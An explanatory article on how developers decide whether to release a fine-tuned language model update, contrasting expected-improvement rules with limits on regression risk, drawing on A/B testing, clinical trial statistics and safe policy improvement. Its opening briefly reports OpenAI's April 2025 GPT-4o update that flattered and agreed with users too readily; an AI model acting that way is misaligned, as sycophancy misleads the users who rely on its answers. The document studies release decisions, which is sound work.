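# Regression risk versus expected improvement as the target for fine-tuning updates

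## What an update decision is, and two ways to judge it

A fine-tuning update is a new version of a language model that people are already using. The developer trains the model further, on chosen examples or on ratings of its answers, and then decides whether to replace the current version. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's account of how it revises the models in ChatGPT, reports five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. For each update, the company tests many small training changes separately, combines them into one model, evaluates that model, and then launches or withholds it. The evidence can conflict. In April 2025, an update did well in tests and in a trial with a small number of users, but some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched it, found that it flattered and agreed with users too readily, and began to withdraw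 it within days.

The model in service is the incumbent, written π0, and the newly trained one is the candidate, π1. If the developer rejects the candidate, the incumbent stays in service as the fallback. The developer can release whichever model should score better on average, or release the candidate only when the chance of ending up with a worse model is below a stated limit. These two rules would nearly always lead to the same choice if test data were unlimited, but they can lead to different choices with the amount of data developers actually have.

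### Post-training, policies and scores

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a vast body of text. Post-training then turns this predictor into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies prompts with good responses and adjusts the model to make those responses more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which one they would prefer. The language model then generates its own responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, the reward model learned from comparisons on 33,000 prompts and the reinforcement learning used 31,000. Leading developers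 now run many rounds of training, and some train separate specialist models and merge them.

Each round of fine-tuning can remove abilities as well as add them, which is one reason a developer cannot assume that more training makes a model better. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "support attrition" for the loss of behaviour that a model showed with appreciable probability before a training stage.

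Given a prompt x, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response y. This probability, written π(y | x), is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that maps each situation to a probability distribution over actions. A language model is therefore a policy, with the prompt as the situation and the whole response as the action. Training shifts these probabilities, so one response from each model is weak evidence of which is better. If the candidate answers a question well nine times in ten and the incumbent seven times in ten, a single side-by-side comparison could easily favour the incumbent.

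The reward r(x, y) is a number that grades a response. It may come from a reward model, a human rater or an automatic check. The average score of a policy is then

J(π) = the mean of r(x, y), over prompts x from a chosen collection and responses y from π.

In the mathematics experiments in *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026), the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, so J is the share of answers that are correct. The true gain from an update is Δ = J(π1) − J(π0). Nobody observes Δ, so a developer computes an estimate, Δ̂, from the two models' scores on a finite set of test prompts. Both Δ and Δ̂ also depend on the choice of prompts and reward. Zhao and colleagues note that "better" may mean preferred by users, more reliable in reasoning, less harmful or cheaper to run.

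A separate quantity measures how far the candidate has moved, whatever the direction. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, of the candidate from the incumbent on a prompt x is

KL(π1 ‖ π0) = the sum over responses y of π1(y | x) · ln[π1(y | x) / π0(y | x)].

The KL divergence is zero when the two models give every response the same probability, and it grows fast when the candidate favours responses that the incumbent almost never gave. Suppose a model can only comply with a request or refuse it, and the incumbent refuses 90% of the time while the candidate refuses 50% of the time. The divergence is 0.51. With the two models swapped it is 0.37, so KL divergence is not a true distance, though practitioners often speak of it as one. Most RLHF training maximises the reward minus β times this divergence, which keeps the new model near its starting point. In Lambert's notation a larger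 β keeps it closer; some papers, among them *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026), define β the other way round. A large divergence can accompany a gain or a loss, but it is still informative, since Lambert reports experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues in which forgetting of earlier tasks rose with the divergence (R² = 0.96).

### The two rules

The rule of expected improvement can be written in a line:

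release the candidate with the largest Δ̂, and keep the incumbent if no Δ̂ is above zero.

With a single candidate, this means accepting any positive estimated gain. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, calls that "the naive rule", which is partly fair in the common case where the same test data are used to pick the winner and to measure its gain. The best of many noisy scores is usually partly due to luck, so the winner's estimated gain is too high on average, and the bias grows with the number of candidates. Sunaryono tested the rule on five collections of prediction tasks, using conventional classifiers instead of language models. Between 12.5% and 25.6% of the updates it accepted brought no improvement on fresh data. Among accepted updates with estimated gains of half a point or less, the range was 38% to 64%. Maximising the expected gain is still a coherent aim, because the fault is in the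 estimate of Δ, and a developer can reduce it by measuring the winner again on new prompts.

The second rule constrains the whole procedure by which a developer tests and releases models:

P(the procedure releases a model with Δ < −ε) ≤ δ.

Here ε is the tolerance, the largest loss that still counts as acceptable, and δ is the error level, the largest accepted probability of breaking the tolerance. The probability is over the random sampling of the test data. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) framed a rule of this form for reinforcement learning, and *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) applies it to new versions of a model already in use. The incumbent has Δ = 0 by definition, so falling back to it can never break the tolerance. A developer who never updates anything therefore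 satisfies the rule. For this reason the rule needs a second one alongside it, and the natural choice is to take the candidate with the highest estimated gain among those that pass.

To apply the second rule, a developer has to know how far off an estimate may be, and usually uses a lower confidence bound. This is a number L, computed from the test data so that it exceeds the true Δ in at most a fraction δ of repetitions with fresh data. The developer releases the candidate only if L ≥ −ε. A bad release then requires L to exceed Δ, which happens at most a fraction δ of the time. If the estimate Δ̂ is roughly normally distributed with standard error σ, then L = Δ̂ − zσ, with z = 1.645 for δ = 5%. Zhang and colleagues also give a bound that assumes no particular distribution. For scores between 0 and 1, with both models answering the same n independent prompts, it is L = Δ̂ − √(2 ln(1/δ) /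 n). Assuming so little makes the deduction large. With a thousand prompts and δ = 5%, it is 0.077, or nearly eight points on a hundred-point scale.

### Two updates on which the rules disagree

Suppose a developer is choosing between update A, with an estimated gain of 3 points and a standard deviation of 4, and update B, with an estimated gain of 1 point and a standard deviation of 0.5. If each true gain is normally distributed around its estimate, the chance that A is worse than the incumbent is the area of the standard normal curve below −3/4, about 23%. For B it is the area below −2, about 2%.

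| | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated gain | 3 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | 4 | 0.5 |
| Chance of being worse than the incumbent | 23% | 2% |
| Average loss if it is worse | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| 95% lower bound on the gain | −3.6 | 0.2 |

A has the higher expected improvement, three points to B's one. Under the second rule, with no tolerance for loss (ε = 0) and an error level of 5%, the developer rejects A and accepts B. B still passes if the developer splits the error level between the two candidates, 2.5% each, to account for testing both. A would pass at the 5% level only if the developer were willing to tolerate a loss of at least 3.6 points.

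A is also a sensible choice. If the two uncertainties are independent, A has about a 69% chance of being better than B, and a developer who faced many such pairs and always took A would come out well ahead in total. The disagreement is also a matter of degree. *Policy Learning with Confidence* (2025) analyses a rule that ranks policies by their estimate minus k standard errors. At k = 0, the rule ranks by expected improvement. A ranks first until k reaches 0.57, and B ranks first from there to k = 2. Beyond that, both fall below zero and the incumbent ranks first.

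### Three meanings of "the probability of getting worse"

The 23% describes update A itself, while the δ in the second rule describes a procedure. A third figure, the share of prompts on which a model gets worse, often has a similar name. A developer who confuses these figures may think they have a protection that they don't have.

Regression risk, the quantity that the second rule limits, is how often, over repeated use, a procedure would put into service a model that breaks the tolerance. Zhang and colleagues state that their guarantee neither gives a probability about the model at hand nor limits the share of bad models among those released. Suppose a developer tests 100 candidates, of which 80 break the tolerance, with a test that passes 5% of the bad ones and half of the good ones. About 4 bad models and 10 good ones go into service. Bad releases make up 4% of the attempts, which is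 within the 5% limit, but 29% of the released models. Sunaryono's percentages above, like the 29%, are shares of accepted updates. Over a series of k updates, the bound on the chance of at least one bad release loosens from δ to kδ, a correction that Thomas (2017) made in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*.

A posterior probability concerns one particular candidate and combines the test data with a prior, which is what the developer believed beforehand. The 23% for A is a posterior probability based on a flat prior, which treats all gains as equally plausible before the test. Under that assumption, the posterior probability that A is worse drops below 5% exactly when the 95% lower bound rises above zero, which is why people switch between the two ideas without noticing. The two no longer match under a different prior. If past updates had true gains scattered around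 zero with a standard deviation of 2, the same measurements would imply an expected gain of 0.6 points for A, with a 37% chance of being worse, and 0.9 points for B, with a 3% chance. Expected improvement would then favor B as well. Part of the disagreement over which rule to use is therefore about how much to believe a large but noisy estimate.

Statisticians disagree about how firmly to separate the two ideas. *Six textbook mistakes in data analysis* (2022) takes the strict view that the true value is fixed, so a given confidence interval either contains it or does not, and that anyone who wants a probability for the single case should compute a Bayesian one. Lee (2026), in *Either a Confidence Interval Covers, or It Doesn't (Or Does It?)*, finds this too restrictive and defends probability statements about a single interval after the data have been collected. *Confidence as Forecast* (2026)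 similarly treats confidence as a forecast of whether the interval covers the true value, made with whatever information the statistician has. That position is reasonable, but it does not justify a developer ignoring background knowledge. If the last nine candidates from the same training recipe failed, the forecast for the tenth should take those failures into account.

You can't tell from the label alone which quantity a system uses. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) describes a release gate for systems that answer questions from a company's documents. It defines "regression risk" as the posterior probability that the candidate's pass rate is more than a set margin, by default 3 percentage points, below the baseline's. By default, the gate blocks the candidate if this probability is 80% or more, sends it to human review if the probability is at least 50% but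 below 80%, and otherwise promotes it. For a symmetric posterior, a probability below 50% means only that the estimated loss is smaller than the margin. So despite the name, this part of the gate is slightly more permissive than the expected-improvement rule, and it would promote update A. In simulations where the candidate was worse, the gate's "decision-grade" profile still promoted it in 22.2% to 35.1% of cases, compared with 29.3% to 41.8% for a naive gate.

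A model can get worse on a share of prompts even when its average gain is almost certain. Suppose a candidate gains 1 point on 95% of prompts and loses 10 points on the rest. With enough data, a developer could be almost certain of its average gain of 0.45 points, yet one prompt in twenty gets a much worse answer. In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) limit this share during training. For each prompt in a safety set, they measure how much less probable the desired safe response has become relative to a reference model. They then limit the fraction of prompts on which the drop exceeds a threshold, using a limit of 5% in their main experiments. They also prove that a cap on the average drop still allows large drops on a minority of prompts. The second rule, as written above with a single average score, can miss such drops, as can the first.

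### What the choice turns on

The arithmetic can't settle whether A or B is the better update, because it leaves out most of what a developer would want to know. It doesn't define what counts as worse, which could be a lower average or a loss on any one language, topic or type of harmful request. It also doesn't establish how much evidence is needed. More testing might narrow A's wide uncertainty, but would cost money and delay the update. For both candidates, it matters whether the score can be trusted, because a precise estimate of the wrong quantity is no protection. Whether errors can be undone matters mostly for A, whose 23% looks less alarming if a staged rollout, in which the update reaches a growing share of users under observation, would expose a bad model early. Every figure in the example takes the incumbent as zero, so the developer would also need to know whether the incumbent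 is a sound baseline.

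## The case for maximising expected improvement

People who favour expected improvement judge an update as one in a long series. A developer releases many updates, and each updated model answers a very large number of prompts. If losing a point on one update does as much harm as gaining a point on another does good, the developer gets the best total by judging every candidate on its expected gain, however uncertain that gain is. Blocking uncertain candidates would then deprive users of the improvement from the good ones.

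### What post-training maximises

Training already pursues an average. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, describe its goal as finding the policy with the highest expected reward, often with a KL penalty for moving away from a reference model. When a developer updates a deployed model, the natural reference is the incumbent, and training then maximises

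J(π) − β · KL(π ‖ π0),

where the divergence is an average over prompts. At β = 0 only expected reward remains. Huang and colleagues find little agreement among leading open models on which objective to optimise, so this formula is a common pattern more than a fixed standard.

If the rewards are known exactly, the best policy multiplies the incumbent's probability for each response by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose answers to a question earn 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and the incumbent is right 70% of the time. With β = 1 the best policy is right 86% of the time, and with β = 0.5 about 95%.

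The incumbent's KL penalty is zero, so the policy that maximises this objective must exceed the incumbent's expected reward by at least β times its divergence from the incumbent. An ideal update therefore never lowers the average training reward. Real training uses sampled responses and an imperfect reward, so the developer must still decide whether to release the updated model. The objective does not limit the probability that the update produces a worse model. Whether the KL penalty can bound harm is a separate question.

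Huang and colleagues also prove that expected reward can rise at every step while the best response becomes exponentially unlikely. They show this on a constructed problem with a single prompt, using a basic training algorithm called REINFORCE. Further progress then becomes extremely slow, and a KL penalty towards the original model does not prevent this. Their remedy is to keep resetting the reference to the latest policy. The goal is still to maximise expected reward, but the result shows that an update's value can't be judged only by its immediate gain.

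### From expected reward to a release rule

If the value of a deployed model is proportional to its average score J, utility is linear, so going from 60 to 61 is worth as much as going from 80 to 81, and a one-point loss cancels a one-point gain. Releasing the candidate is then worth Δ relative to keeping the incumbent. Given the test data, the expected value of releasing is the posterior mean of Δ, so the developer should release whenever that mean is positive. For a given mean, the spread of the posterior doesn't affect the decision, because the mean already counts bad outcomes at their full size.

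The p-value doesn't affect the decision either. It is the probability of an estimate at least as high as the observed one if the true gain were zero, and a developer can expect to gain from a release even when the p-value is 0.3. Update A from the earlier example has a 23% chance of being worse, but it passes even under the sceptical prior that cut its expected gain to 0.6 points.

Azevedo, Mao and colleagues (2020), in *The A/B Testing Problem with Gaussian Priors*, work out how strict this rule is. (An A/B test shows two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users.) If true gains have a normal distribution with mean M and standard deviation s, and the estimate has standard error σ, the posterior mean is positive exactly when

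Δ̂ / σ > −M · σ / s².

The threshold is zero when M = 0. With s = σ = 1, it reaches the conventional 1.645 only if M = −1.645, which would mean that just one proposal in twenty is an improvement. A significance test is therefore the right rule only for a developer whose candidates are nearly all bad. In a numerical example where the average innovation cuts revenue by 5%, with a standard deviation of 5, the best thresholds are between 0.29 and 0.57 wherever an experiment is worth running.

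### A worked example

Suppose a developer's proposed updates have true gains drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and tests measure each gain with independent noise, also of standard deviation 1. The posterior mean is then half the estimate, so a developer maximising expected improvement releases every update with an estimate above zero. A developer who requires a 95% lower bound above zero releases only updates with estimates above 1.645.

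If a rejected proposal counts as zero, the average gain per proposal at cut-off c is φ(c/√2)/√2, where φ is the standard normal density. This is 0.28 at c = 0 and 0.14 at c = 1.645. The stricter cut-off halves the average gain because it rejects 77% of the candidates that are better than the incumbent, compared with 25% at c = 0, but it also cuts harmful releases from 12.5% of proposals to 0.75%.

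| | Cut-off 0 | Cut-off 0.70 | Cut-off 1.645 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals released | 50% | 31% | 12% |
| Proposals that become harmful releases | 12.5% | 4.8% | 0.75% |
| Average gain per proposal | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Average value if losses count 3.5 times | 0.136 | 0.202 | 0.137 |

The lenient cut-off's 0.28 is a net figure. Good releases add 0.341 per proposal and harmful ones subtract 0.058. With the strict cut-off, the two amounts are 0.146 and 0.002. If each point of loss counts λ times as much as a point of gain, the lenient cut-off is worth 0.341 − 0.058λ and the strict one 0.146 − 0.002λ. These values are equal when λ is about 3.5, and the strict cut-off is better when λ is higher.

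The best rule is to release a candidate when its expected gain, counting only the outcomes in which it is better, exceeds λ times its expected loss in the others. For a developer who knows that λ is 3.5, the cut-off is about 0.70, which is worth almost 50% more than either releasing at any positive estimate or using a cut-off of 1.645. A cut-off of 1.645 is best only when losses count about 20 times as much as gains. Disliking regressions is therefore no reason to reject expected utility, since the best cut-off for any known loss ratio is itself an expected-utility rule. Releasing at any positive estimate is the special case with λ = 1 and a prior centred on zero.

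### Statistical treatment rules

Medicine has had this dispute for longer. The usual practice is to keep standard care unless a trial shows, at the 5% level, that a new treatment is better. Manski (2026), in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, repeats three complaints about this practice from earlier work with Tetenov. First, convention allows a 5% chance of adopting a treatment that is no better but a 10% to 20% chance of missing one that is better, and testing theory does not justify the imbalance. Second, the test does not account for how much worse off patients are when the result is wrong. Third, the standard theory covers only comparisons between two treatments, although a doctor may have several to choose from.

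Manski's main illustration is an early trial of the drug pair lopinavir–ritonavir in severe COVID-19. Of the 99 patients assigned to the drugs, 19 died within 28 days, against 25 of the 100 on standard care alone. The confidence interval for the difference in mortality ran from 17.3 percentage points lower with the drugs to 5.7 points higher. Because it included zero, the investigators concluded that "no benefit was observed". Manski thinks a clinician could reasonably have read the result as suggestive evidence in the drugs' favour. The much larger British RECOVERY trial later found that the drugs did not reduce deaths, which weakens the example as support for acting on estimates. It still illustrates that an interval containing zero is no evidence that the effect is zero.

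Manski's alternative comes from the statistician Abraham Wald, who treated a decision rule as a complete plan for turning any possible data into an action and judged it by its average result over repeated samples. *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (Manski, 2019) compares three ways to choose such a plan when the true state of the world is unknown. A Bayesian averages over a prior. The maximin rule picks the plan with the best worst-case outcome. The minimax-regret rule picks the plan with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the shortfall from what the best action would have achieved. With two options, regret is the probability of choosing wrongly times the size of the resulting loss.

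Minimax regret leads to much the same rule without a prior. Manski reports that, in common trial designs, choosing the treatment with the higher average outcome comes close to minimising maximum regret. In the worked example, with noise of standard deviation 1, a developer who releases at any positive estimate has a regret of at most 0.17, whatever the true gain. With a cut-off of 1.645, the regret can reach 0.84, because the developer will often reject a candidate that is about 1.5 points better. This calculation weighs losses and gains equally, so someone who rejects that premise will not accept the result.

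Trials judged by regret also need fewer patients. The melanoma trial MSLT-II enrolled 1,939 patients, and its designers accepted a 17% chance of missing a five-point difference in survival, which amounts to a regret of 0.17 × 0.05 = 0.0085. Using a measure of welfare that combined survival with one side effect of surgery, Manski and Tetenov found that 488 patients would have been enough to keep regret that low. *Smaller clinical trials for decision making* reports that in another trial, statistical significance became harder to reach as the sample shrank, but the economic case for adopting the treatment barely changed.

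Manski concedes that placing the burden of proof on a new treatment may be reasonable when standard care is known to work well. This bears on deployed models, because a language model that has served millions of people without serious trouble is more like proven standard care than like the care available for COVID-19 in early 2020, when nobody had a good treatment.

### What product tests have found

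Companies that test website designs make the same kind of decision thousands of times. Feit and Berman (2018), in *Test & Roll*, consider a marketer who tries two versions on some customers and then gives the better performer to everyone else. They argue that false positives do little harm here. If the versions are equally good and switching is free, either choice is fine. A mistake is serious only when the versions differ greatly, which also makes the difference easy to detect.

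Feit and Berman use 2,101 past website tests to set their prior, then plan a test for a site that expects 100,000 visitors. The most profitable design shows each version to 2,284 people, against 18,468 for a conventional significance test. It picks the worse page 10% of the time, compared with 3.6%, but still yields 476 more clicks in total (69,536 against 69,060). These figures measure the clicks lost to an oversized test, not the loss from a strict cut-off, because Feit and Berman assume that the marketer picks the better performer in both cases. Half the customers in a website test also see the worse page while it runs, but testing candidate models on stored prompts exposes no users to the worse model, so a longer test mainly adds expense and delay.

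Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018), in *A/B Testing*, an early version of the paper published in 2020 as *A/B Testing with Fat Tails*, model a risk-neutral firm with many ideas to test. They prove that the firm should implement every idea with a positive posterior mean, and that the usual 5% significance rule is not optimal. They estimate the spread of true gains from about 1,505 experiments on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, and find very fat tails, meaning that most ideas do almost nothing while a few have very large effects. With tails this fat, the firm does best to run many small tests, since even a rough test will reveal a rare large success.

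The best cut-off is sensitive to small costs. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) uses a prior close to the Bing estimates to calculate when a firm should accept an idea. If implementation costs nothing, the firm should accept any idea that scores more than 0.47 standard errors above zero, a p-value of 32%. If implementation costs as much as a 0.01% loss of quality, the cut-off rises to 2.39 standard errors, a p-value of 0.85%, which is much stricter than the conventional 5%. When most ideas do nothing, a modest positive result is probably luck, so the expected gain is tiny and even a tiny cost exceeds it. Replacing a language model is rarely free, since customers may have to retest whatever they built on the old one. A developer who aims to maximise expected improvement could therefore still need a demanding threshold.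 Whether gains from fine-tuning have fat tails is unknown, and the 2018 paper warns against applying the Bing results to newer products.

### Greedy, pessimistic and optimistic choice

A developer often knows much more about some options than about others. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, study this situation in a simple form. There are k options, and option i comes with a fixed set of nᵢ past results whose average is mᵢ. Nobody can collect more data, and the task is to pick one option. The rules they compare all choose the option with the highest value of

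mᵢ + α / √nᵢ.

With α = 0, the choice is greedy and picks the option with the best average, without adjusting it. A negative α makes the choice pessimistic by marking down options with few results, and a positive α makes it optimistic.

Greedy, pessimistic and optimistic choice all have worst-case regret within a logarithmic factor of the best possible. How well each does on a particular problem depends on which options have plenty of data. Pessimistic choice does well if at least one good option is well tested. Optimistic choice does well if the well-tested options are the poor ones, because any untested option is then likely to be better. Greedy choice has a strong guarantee only when a good option and every option worse than it have plenty of data, and in that case the other two also do well. Xiao and colleagues also prove that no rule comes close to the best on every problem, because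 any rule that does well on one has regret arbitrarily many times larger than necessary on another.

In simulations with two options, pessimistic and optimistic choice each won half the time, but as the number of options grew, pessimistic choice soon won almost every time. This is because optimistic choice wins only when the well-tested options are exactly the worst ones. If five of ten options, picked at random, have plenty of data, the chance that they are the five worst is 1 in 252.

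These results give some support to caution about replacing an incumbent with a long record, since it is well tested and usually decent. They give less support to caution in ranking the candidates, because the three rules pick the same option when every option has the same number of results, and a developer who runs all candidates on the same prompts is roughly in that position. Greedy choice in this comparison also uses no prior. A posterior mean lowers a high estimate based on little data, as it did with update A, so a Bayesian who maximises expected improvement already gets part of the benefit of pessimism.

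### Rare catastrophic losses

The most serious objection to averaging is that a few disasters can outweigh everything else. In principle, the expected-utility rule accounts for this. Suppose a candidate brings a one-point gain and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a failure as bad as losing 20,000 points. The expected loss from the failure is 2 points, so a developer following the rule would reject the candidate. If the chance were 1 in 100,000, the expected loss would be 0.2 points and the developer would accept it. No ordinary test can distinguish these two cases, so the decision depends on what the developer assumed beforehand.

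Defenders can fairly reply that a limit on regression risk does no better if it uses the same scores. A lower bound on the average of a thousand test results cannot reveal a failure that never occurred in them. This shows that the rival rule has the same weakness, but it doesn't give the expected-improvement rule a reliable way to detect such failures. Feit and Berman accept this limitation of their own method, and recommend other approaches for decision makers who are averse to risk or who would suffer large losses from deploying an inferior option. The case for averaging is strongest when the stakes are low and the developer can notice and reverse a bad update before it does much harm.

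### Unknown loss ratios

An expected-utility rule can often be applied with only a range for the loss ratio, which is the weight of a regression relative to an equal improvement. This matters because few developers could say whether that ratio is 2 or 20. In the worked example, the best cut-off is 0.39 for a ratio of 2 and about 1.27 for a ratio of 10, so a developer who is sure that the ratio lies between 2 and 10 can rule out cut-offs of both 0 and 1.645.

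Setting an error level also implies a ratio between the weight given to losses and the weight given to gains, and that ratio changes with the precision of the test. If the noise in the example has a standard deviation of 2, a cut-off of 1.645 standard errors (the 5% level) is the best choice when losses count about 6.5 times as much as gains. With noise of 0.5, the same cut-off is best only if losses count 48 times as much. A developer who keeps to 5% while improving its tests is acting as though regressions had become far worse. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, a 2026 paper that applies the same criticism to hypothesis tests, recommends minimax regret and adds that a decision maker whose evidence fits several hypotheses need not accept one and reject the rest.

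Part of the objection still holds. The developer gets most of the benefit from a successful update, while users suffer much of the harm from a bad one, so they may disagree about the loss ratio. An outsider can also check a stated error level more easily than a loss ratio and a prior that exist only in the developer's judgement.

### Choosing the best of many noisy candidates

A developer who tests many candidates and releases the top scorer will usually get a smaller improvement than the test estimated. With 20 candidates in the worked example, the highest estimate averages 2.64, but the true gain of the candidate with that estimate averages 1.32, half as much. That candidate is still likely to be a good choice. But if releasing an update had its own drawbacks, or the prior were less favourable, the overestimate could lead the developer to release a candidate that should have been rejected.

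Bayesians reply that the posterior mean already corrects for this. In the example, it halves every estimate, turning 2.64 into 1.32, however many candidates there were. The correction requires the right prior. Azevedo and colleagues recommend estimating the prior from past tests (empirical Bayes) and show that its shape matters. If the prior has fat tails, a developer should shrink small estimates heavily and leave extreme ones almost alone, whereas a normal prior shrinks all of them in the same proportion and can be badly wrong.

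Bing could estimate the shape of its prior from about 1,505 experiments. OpenAI's account of GPT-4o covers only five major updates, though the company tested many smaller changes for each. A prior based on so short a record is partly guesswork, and Manski quotes the statistician James Berger's warning that a Bayesian analysis can be "terrible in a practical sense" if the prior is inappropriate. Even a good prior corrects only for sampling noise. If the reward model consistently scores some kind of answer too highly, selection will favour the candidates that give it, and shrinking their scores will not reveal the error.

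## The case for testing each update before accepting it

A developer with no reliable prior and no agreed loss ratio can still limit the chance of releasing a worse model by testing each candidate on data that wasn't used to choose it. This limit holds however good or bad past updates were. However, this testing also leads the developer to reject many good updates.

The method comes from fields such as medicine and advertising, where trying out a bad policy can hurt patients or lose money. Researchers there wanted a lower bound on a new policy's score before anyone used it, so they had to calculate it from records of what the old policy did.

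### Scoring a candidate from the incumbent's records

Off-policy evaluation estimates one policy's score from another policy's data. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, added a lower confidence bound, which earlier methods lacked. Their method starts from importance sampling, which reweights the incumbent's records to represent the candidate's behaviour. If the candidate would take some action twice as often as the incumbent did, each record of that action counts double.

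Each record is a trajectory τ, the full sequence of situations s, actions a and rewards in one run. Its return R(τ) is the total reward, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The importance weight of a trajectory with T steps is

w(τ) = [π1(a₁ | s₁) / π0(a₁ | s₁)] × … × [π1(a_T | s_T) / π0(a_T | s_T)],

and the importance-weighted return is w(τ) · R(τ). The average of these weighted returns is an unbiased estimate of the candidate's score. The incumbent's probability of producing a trajectory cancels against the denominator of its weight, which leaves the candidate's probability. If the candidate sometimes takes actions that the incumbent never takes, the estimate is too low, because the records contain no trace of them.

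Suppose a model can give either a short or a detailed answer, and the developer has 100 recorded answers from the current version, each marked good (1) or bad (0).

| | Short answers | Detailed answers |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent's probability | 80% | 20% |
| Candidate's probability | 40% | 60% |
| Recorded answers | 80 | 20 |
| Good answers among them | 40 | 16 |
| Importance weight | 0.5 | 3 |

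The incumbent's score is 56/100 = 0.56. The estimate for the candidate is (40 × 0.5 + 16 × 3)/100 = 0.68. The developer can calculate this without running the candidate, but 48 of the 68 weighted points come from only 16 records. The weighted returns have a standard deviation of 1.04. If the developer had sampled 100 fresh answers from the candidate and found 68 good ones, the standard deviation would have been 0.47. The sample size needed for a given precision grows with the square of the standard deviation, so the developer needs about five recorded answers for every fresh one to get the same precision.

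### Three lower bounds

In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas and colleagues compare three ways to turn n weighted returns into a lower bound L. The most cautious is a concentration inequality, a formula that holds for any distribution of non-negative values. It first cuts every value above some level c down to c. If m and s are the mean and standard deviation after this cut, then

L = m − s · √(2 ln(2/δ) / n) − 7c · ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

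Cutting large values can only lower the average, so it never makes the candidate look better. A high c makes the last term large, while a low c discards much of the score. The method uses a twentieth of the values to choose c and the rest to compute the bound. In the example, with δ = 5% and the most favourable c of at least 1, L is only 0.17.

The second bound comes from Student's t-test, which assumes that the average of the weighted returns is normally distributed. This assumption becomes reasonable with enough records, but importance-weighted returns often have a long upper tail, so the number needed can be very large. In the example, the t-test gives a bound of 0.51.

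The third method is a bootstrap. The program draws 2,000 new data sets from the recorded one, with replacement, and computes the average of each. It then takes the bound from the low end of these averages, after correcting for bias and skew. This assumes that the records are representative enough of the wider population. In the example, the bootstrap gives a bound of about 0.52.

All three bounds fall short of the incumbent's 0.56, so a developer with no tolerance for loss would keep the incumbent despite the estimate of 0.68. With 100 fresh answers from the candidate, the t-test bound would be 0.60 and the candidate would pass. (Both comparisons treat 0.56 as exactly known, which it isn't.)

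Thomas and colleagues tested how often each bound fails by drawing 20 to 2,000 values from a distribution with a similar long tail, and repeating this 100,000 times. The concentration bound never exceeded the true mean. The t-test bound rarely exceeded it with small samples, but its error rate approached the permitted 5% with large ones. The bootstrap's error rate stayed near 5% at all sample sizes, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas, 2015) reports a rerun with a million trials that puts it slightly above 5%. Only the concentration bound therefore gives a strict guarantee, and even that assumes that future conditions match those in the records.

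### One candidate, one test

A developer can't test many policies on the same data without raising the chance of accepting one that is worse than the current policy. If two policies are both worse, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 10%. In preliminary experiments, Thomas chose and tested policies on the same data and found error rates far above the limit.

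The algorithm divides the records, using a fifth of them to choose a single candidate and the other four fifths to test that candidate once. If L is at least the baseline, which the user usually sets to the incumbent's estimated score, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the incumbent stays in use. The guarantee doesn't depend on how the algorithm chose the candidate, because the test data had no influence on the choice.

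The choice of candidate still matters for progress, since a candidate that scores very well on a fifth of the data may fail the test on the rest. The algorithm therefore predicts the bound L that each policy it considers will get in the test. Among the policies predicted to pass, it picks the one with the best estimated score. If none are predicted to pass, it picks the one with the highest predicted L.

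This search tends to overfit when there is little data, so a second version considers only mixtures of the incumbent and another policy. If the other policy's share is 50%, an action the incumbent takes 40% of the time can end up anywhere between 20% and 70%. The algorithm chooses the share by cross-validation, repeatedly fitting on part of the data and checking on the rest.

None of this guarantees an improvement. Thomas gives an extreme example of an algorithm that satisfies the 5% limit by ignoring its data, answering "No Solution Found" 95% of the time and otherwise returning a bad policy. He later dropped the name "high confidence policy improvement" for this reason and called the method "safe policy improvement". An older method, conservative policy iteration, does guarantee progress when the current policy is far from the best, but it needs so much data that, on a small test problem,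 it could not have made one change within the range of the experiments.

### Gridworld, mountain car and digital marketing

Thomas and colleagues tested the method on three problems, with an error level of 5% and the initial policy's estimated score as the baseline. The first is a gridworld, a four-by-four board on which an agent must get from one corner to the opposite one within ten moves. The second is mountain car, a standard benchmark in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. The third is a marketing problem that uses data from a Fortune 20 company, where the task is to choose advertisements for visitors to a website.

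On mountain car, the algorithm did not change the policy with 50 trajectories when it used the concentration bound. It improved the policy with 900, or with 400 when it searched only mixtures. The bootstrap needed as few as 50, and the t-test needed a number between the two. With 5,000 trajectories, all three versions found an optimal policy. They ranked in the same order on the other problems. In Thomas's later gridworld experiments, only the bootstrap combined with mixtures changed the policy after 50 trajectories, but every version improved it within 700 trajectories.

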